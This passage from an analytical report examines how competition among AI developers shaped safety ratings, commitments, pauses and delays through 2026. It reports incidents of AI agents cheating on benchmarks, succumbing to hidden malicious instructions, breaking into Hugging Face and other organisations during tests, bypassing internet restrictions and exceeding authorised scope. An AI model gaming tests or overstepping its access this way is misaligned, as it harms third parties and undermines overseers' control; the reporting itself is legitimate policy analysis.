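Outside evaluators can check some of this. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI has announced what Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators". The arrangements may differ a good deal in depth. They are also a poor guide to spending, since developers mainly give evaluators access rather than money.

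Independent tests of finished models measure results instead of effort. Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. These attacks succeeded in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases.

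Google ranks near the bottom or at the top, depending on the test and the model. Flash is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, so it doesn't represent the company's best work well. Tests also can't show how much a developer spent to achieve a low rate.

### What the ratings measure

Ratings combine many such signs into one score. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns for AI regulation. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer judged against absolute standards and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with a C+.

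The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect that summer's incidents and pauses. They also measure openness, not just safety. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than any other area. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for *existential safety*, which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI.

The survey may have affected the ranking too. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they fill the bottom four places. Companies that neglect safety may also be less likely to answer surveys, or these four may have lost marks for safety work they did not report. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the assessment framework does not suit developers of open models. This is partly right, because a developer cannot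 monitor a model that other people run on their own machines. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, and the reviewers criticised it for lacking one.

A company could raise its safety grade from the Future of Life Institute at little cost. The institute lists improvements that companies could make "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblower policy.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies identify, analyse, treat and govern their risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Google scored below Meta even though it had held the capability record that spring, a record Meta has never held.

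Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how many of 100 items they disclose about their data, their models and how the models are used. It does not measure the quality of their safety work. IBM came first in the December 2025 edition with 95 points, compared with an average of about 41, although it is far from the capability frontier.

### Do leaders get better ratings?

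The table lists nine rated developers and two neolabs that neither index covers. Capability gaps are in ECI points, measured at the release of each developer's latest model in Epoch's September 2026 data.

| Developer | Type | Capability position | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stanford transparency, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier incumbent, began as a start-up | Held the record | C+ (2.66) | 46 |
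| OpenAI | Frontier incumbent, began as a start-up | Held the previous record, 0.8 lower | C (2.28) | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | Established firm and frontier incumbent | Last held the record in December 2025 | C (2.01) | 41 |
| Meta | Established firm | 7.3 behind | D+ (1.32) | 31 |
| Z.ai | Entrant | Has never led | D- (0.88) | Not rated |
| Alibaba | Established firm | 6.1 behind | D- (0.87) | 26 |
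| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Start-up by origin, now inside SpaceX | 6.3 behind | F (0.65) | 14 |
| DeepSeek | Entrant | 7.3 behind | F (0.47) | 32 |
| Mistral | Entrant | 19.2 behind, with a mid-sized model | F (0.33) | 18 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Neolab | About 12 behind | Not rated | Not rated |
| Safe Superintelligence | Neolab | No public model | Not rated | Not rated |

A company's position correlates quite strongly with its safety grade. The three companies that have held the record average 2.32, and the other six average 0.75. The gap remains without Anthropic, as OpenAI and Google average 2.15.

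Company age matters much less, and here Anthropic makes a difference. The three established firms average 1.40, and the six that began as start-ups average 1.21. Without Anthropic, the start-up average falls to 0.92 and the gap more than doubles. The claim that young companies are about as careful as old ones therefore depends heavily on one company with unusual founders.

If grades had nothing to do with position, the three record-holders would fill the top three places out of nine by chance once in 84 times. Without Anthropic, the other two would fill the top two places out of eight once in 28 times. These odds make the result look stronger than it is, because they are calculated as if the companies were independent and the comparison had been chosen in advance. All three record-holders are also American, rich and used to publishing long safety documents in English. They all answered the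 survey and keep their best models closed. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

Distance from the record explains little of the difference in scores among companies that have never held it. Meta and DeepSeek were both 7.3 points behind, but Meta's score is almost three times DeepSeek's. On Stanford's index, OpenAI gains almost no advantage from leading and scores only three points above DeepSeek.

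Following the same company over time is more informative, but the cases conflict. In the institute's 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or worse, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI held the capability record at the time. Meta had come within a point of the record that summer, and its grade has since risen while its models have fallen further behind. xAI nearly tied for the lead in July 2025, then fell back, and its grade dropped from a D to an F. The panel and the indicators have changed between editions, so small changes in grade mean little.

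This evidence doesn't link ratings to spending. Anthropic is the only developer with a usable figure for its safety compute, and one company isn't enough to calculate a correlation.

### Start-ups founded on a safety claim

Founders' promises have not reliably predicted their companies' work on safety so far. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and their company has the highest grade. Elon Musk also presented xAI in 2023 as a safer way to build AI, arguing that a maximally curious system would want to keep humanity around. Three years later, the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

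Safe Superintelligence (SSI) makes the strongest safety claim of any neolab, because it says safety is the company's whole purpose. Sutskever also has an obvious reason to want control of his own compute after what happened to the Superalignment team. Outsiders know roughly how much money SSI has raised, how many people it employs and that it has released nothing, but they don't know how it divides its chips between safety and capability, or whether it would accept that distinction. Counting its whole budget as safety investment would put its share at 100%, compared with 6% for Anthropic, but the two figures would use different definitions of safety investment.

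SSI is small in absolute terms. Its $8 billion would pay for about five years of safety compute at Anthropic's current rate of spending, if it spent nothing on staff or anything else.

Having no product protects SSI from some of the pressure other developers face, since it has no customers to lose and no launch date to meet. It also removes the usual occasions for scrutiny, because there is no system card to read and no model for Gray Swan to attack. Without releasing a model, SSI could still invite evaluators in or publish its compute split, as Anthropic has done.

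## What happened to safety commitments under competitive pressure

Between April 2025 and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened a written safety promise, and each later slowed its own training. To test whether rivals caused such changes, researchers would need competitive shocks with known dates, safety measures with known dates, and some developers that the shocks did not hit. Suppose one developer cuts its testing period from 30 days to 10 after a rival takes the lead. If an unthreatened developer cuts its own period from 30 days to 22 over the same months, because automated tests have become faster, rivalry explains a change of only

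(10 − 30) − (22 − 30) = −12 days.

The ECI record dates the shocks, but developers seldom publish how long their tests last or how many people work on safety. There are also almost no unaffected developers to compare against, because a new record threatens every firm near the frontier. Safe Superintelligence may come closest, since it has no customers to lose, but it publishes nothing that researchers could compare. The sample is also very small. If a shock hits one of five developers, that developer has a one-in-five chance of showing the largest fall in safety work even if the shock had no effect. Dated cases can still provide evidence against an explanation, but they cannot measure the size of an effect.

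### Shorter tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to test new models, compared with months previously. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts may be true, since the time spent on testing is a poor measure of how thorough it is.

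The timing fits the sources' account. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the ECI record from OpenAI on 31 March, and OpenAI took it back with o3 on 16 April, so the report appeared during one of the short periods when OpenAI was behind. But OpenAI had already previewed o3 in December 2024, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January. It is hard to say which rival, if any, caused the hurry.

The day before it released o3, OpenAI revised its safety framework. It wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

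This clause is easier to defend for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so once a rival has released one, OpenAI's own filters prevent less harm. In contrast, the risks of accidents inside developers' own systems add up across developers. If five developers each run an independent 1% risk of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 4.4%, and it would still fall if the other developers were more careless. A rival's weak safety practices are therefore a poor reason for a company to relax control of its own agents.

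In the same weeks, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its version of a system card, and published one about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and it was the most capable one on the ECI. The delay meant that outsiders had to wait to read about Google's tests, but it doesn't show that Google skipped any.

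Some safeguards grew stronger in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. Several also added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic activated its stricter protections against this danger in May, a few weeks after OpenAI gave itself more freedom to respond to careless rivals.

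### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original framework from September 2023, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains three promises that depend on competitors. They concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

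| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and to delay until it can |
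| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against even one careless rival, the most dangerous kind of race in many of the formal models. New entrants also make the promise to match careful competitors harder to trigger. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of proving that its safeguards are strong, all four succeed 41% of the time. A fifth competitor lowers the chance to 33%, and the promise would not apply at all if an entrant reached the frontier with weak safeguards.

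Anthropic's main reason for changing its pledge is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on pressure it expected, and the change is hard to link to any particular rival's move. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

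The accompanying announcement gives other reasons that would apply even without rivals. Anthropic (2026) found that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models arrived before they finished. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report describes the strictest standard for protecting a model's parameters as "currently not possible".

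How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old pledge was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier versions as a commitment to pause, with safeguards meant to keep risk at an acceptable level. A defender of the change argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The defender concedes that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the commitment was stronger. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

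If the employees said this, outsiders who trusted the pledge were relying on a commitment Anthropic could withdraw when it became burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for withdrawing it openly, arguing that breaking a commitment officially is more honest than breaking it silently.

Later revisions restored some safeguards. In its record of changes, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The same month, it let the trust that elects most of its board request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. The clarification about pausing doesn't bind the company to anything, but the trust's new powers take some control away from management.

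Anthropic kept investing in safeguards after it weakened its promise to stop development. It replaced part of the old system with public goals and grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

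### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident and, separately, early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

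Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause in training models for deployment lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra six days later. The frontier has been advancing by about 14 ECI points a year, so even a full two-week delay to OpenAI's models would have set them back by about half a point, too little to measure reliably with the index.

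On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

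On 20 September, after OpenAI's first pause, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images, and that agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

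*OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described this pause as a real competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The sacrifice may have been smaller than usual, because a developer with customers waiting can use idle training chips to serve them. OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan earlier that month, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

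A week later, OpenAI also abandoned a release, the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is stronger evidence of caution than a short pause in training, because OpenAI already had a product to sell. It launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month.

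### Calls to slow down, and the replies

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. It also called on governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and on the United States to seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators that access. Siddiqui reports that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rivals, at a staff meeting.

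*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on tools for pacing. Critics repeated the warning that government intervention could protect incumbents. The executives' support is weak evidence of restraint because they could voice it without giving anything up.

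Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less receptive. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that the industry needed no common slowdown and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement. But Meta's latest model was then about seven points behind the record, and the delay put little pressure on other companies. Outsiders also can't tell how long the model would have taken to finish anyway.

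Meta also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits its six signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Signatories can therefore race while complying fully, and they risk only embarrassment if they fail to comply.

The promise of embedded evaluators went further on paper, but Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have kept all of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that they are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Competition may contribute to this, since a company could be willing to show outsiders its safety problems but still fear that they will learn how its next model works.

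### Anthropic's six-week delay

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued earlier in the year that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown needed several laboratories in several countries to stop together and verify one another's conduct. On 30 November it nevertheless announced that it had delayed its next model without waiting for a matching promise.

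Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training by six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier that month. If the next release slips by the full six weeks, the delay would amount to about 1.6 ECI points of lost progress at the frontier's recent pace. That is close to the two-point gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so Anthropic could lose the lead.

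Anthropic wants to use the pause to improve its models' alignment and make their parameters harder to steal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from training and inference teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. A hundred people is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 Anthropic employed in September. They must be a larger share of its model-building staff, and several of those moving are senior leaders.

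Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, at least four times as long. The difference is consistent with his view that rivals should have to accept the longer delay too.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all reported models overstepping their limits in tests since July. Anthropic also faced pressure from former supporters. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared it unsafe a few days before its stock-market listing.

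The listing may have made the delay easier to afford, since Anthropic had just raised a great deal of money. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, adding roughly $90 billion to its value. This doesn't establish that investors reward caution, because buyers may have been responding to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption.

OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and a requirement to prove that safeguards are adequate at each new level. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves enforcement open. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published its own figures. Its chief scientist admitted that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders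 also cannot check them, so a rival could not rely on them to confirm that OpenAI had slowed down.

### What was left in December

| Measure | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Dropped in February; the version of July 2026 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors |
| OpenAI's August hold on its largest training run | Ended on 28 August |
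| OpenAI's September pause | Unclear whether any of it remains |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic and announced by OpenAI, with narrower access than promised, according to Mowshowitz |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary and without penalties |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | In force until January, when Anthropic will decide whether to extend it |

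OpenAI presumably had to test GPT-6.2 before releasing it, so before November it must have at least partly lifted its pause on evaluating the most capable models. The pause is hard to count as safety investment because OpenAI announced no end date, so outsiders cannot tell how much development the pause prevented.

### Three explanations

The table compares three possible explanations with the main cases: rivalry drives safety down, incidents drive it up, and leaders can be more cautious than followers. "Silent" means that the explanation makes no prediction about the case.

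| Case | Rivalry lowers safety | Incidents raise it | Leaders can afford caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests and its clause on rivals, 2025 | Fits | Silent | Fits: OpenAI had just lost the record |
| Google's late model card, 2025 | Fits | Silent | Does not fit: Google had just taken the record |
| New safeguards against biological weapons, 2025 | Does not fit | Does not fit: test results prompted them | Unclear |
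| Anthropic's dropped pledge, February 2026 | Fits | Silent | Fits: OpenAI held the record |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model, August and September 2026 | Does not fit | Fits | Doubtful: any lead was small |
| Anthropic's August pauses | Does not fit | Fits | Doubtful: any lead was small |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Does not fit | Unclear | Does not fit: Meta was well behind |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Does not fit | Does not fit, on Amodei's account | Doubtful: it shared the lead |

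Rivalry explains what companies promised better than what they did. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote provisions into their frameworks that gave them room to do less if a rival was careless. But both accepted their most expensive delays in the autumn of 2026, when they were within about two points of each other, contrary to the simple rule that closer competition means less safety.

Competition can also increase safety work when that work is easy to copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but OpenAI did match the promise of embedded evaluators. In its November reply, OpenAI offered proposals and pointed to its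 earlier pause, but it did not announce a new delay to match Anthropic's.

The incident explanation fits the timing of the summer pauses, and OpenAI named its incident as a reason for pausing. It also fits their difference in scale, since OpenAI had the largest known incident and announced the broadest pause. Google fits less well, because it also reported models overstepping their limits but is not known to have paused training. The effect of an incident may also fade quickly. OpenAI restarted its largest run within about six weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the next serious incident came about three weeks after that.

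The period when leads were wide provides better evidence that leaders are cautious. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months when it had no close rival, but its testing took days once it had one. Yet during the same lead it reportedly denied its Superalignment team the compute it had promised. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without a wide lead. Their conduct is closer to the case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* where two evenly matched firms slow down because each expects the other to, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could verify what the other was doing.

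Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro can be evidence for or against this explanation, because Google was a follower when it was preparing the release but the leader by the time it released the model.

### Do responses to challengers predict safety investment?

The companies' earlier responses to challengers are a poor guide to these safety decisions, because similar responses preceded quite different ones. OpenAI declared a code red in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT faster, and paused training eight months later. Meta spent heavily to rebuild its laboratory and later delayed a model. Google also declared an emergency and reorganised, but it published its safety information late when it took the lead. Anthropic had no comparable public emergency. It dropped its pledge to pause, but also chose to delay a model. Four companies are too few, however, to rule out a relation between competitive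 responses and safety decisions.

Written promises did not predict companies' behavior much better. Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the November delay, because the company shared the lead and had no proof that every competitor was safe. Someone who had read only the policy would have expected Anthropic to keep going.

Anthropic will review its delay in January 2027, and it plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its decision will be a more useful test of how competition affects safety commitments. If a rival opens a clear lead before then and Anthropic resumes without meeting its safety goals, rivalry would be the best explanation. If Anthropic extends the delay while behind, the claim that only leaders can be cautious would lose support. Anthropic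 has also published one figure for the share of research compute it uses for safety, 6% in July. A second figure, measured the same way after the staff have moved, would show whether the delay changed that share.
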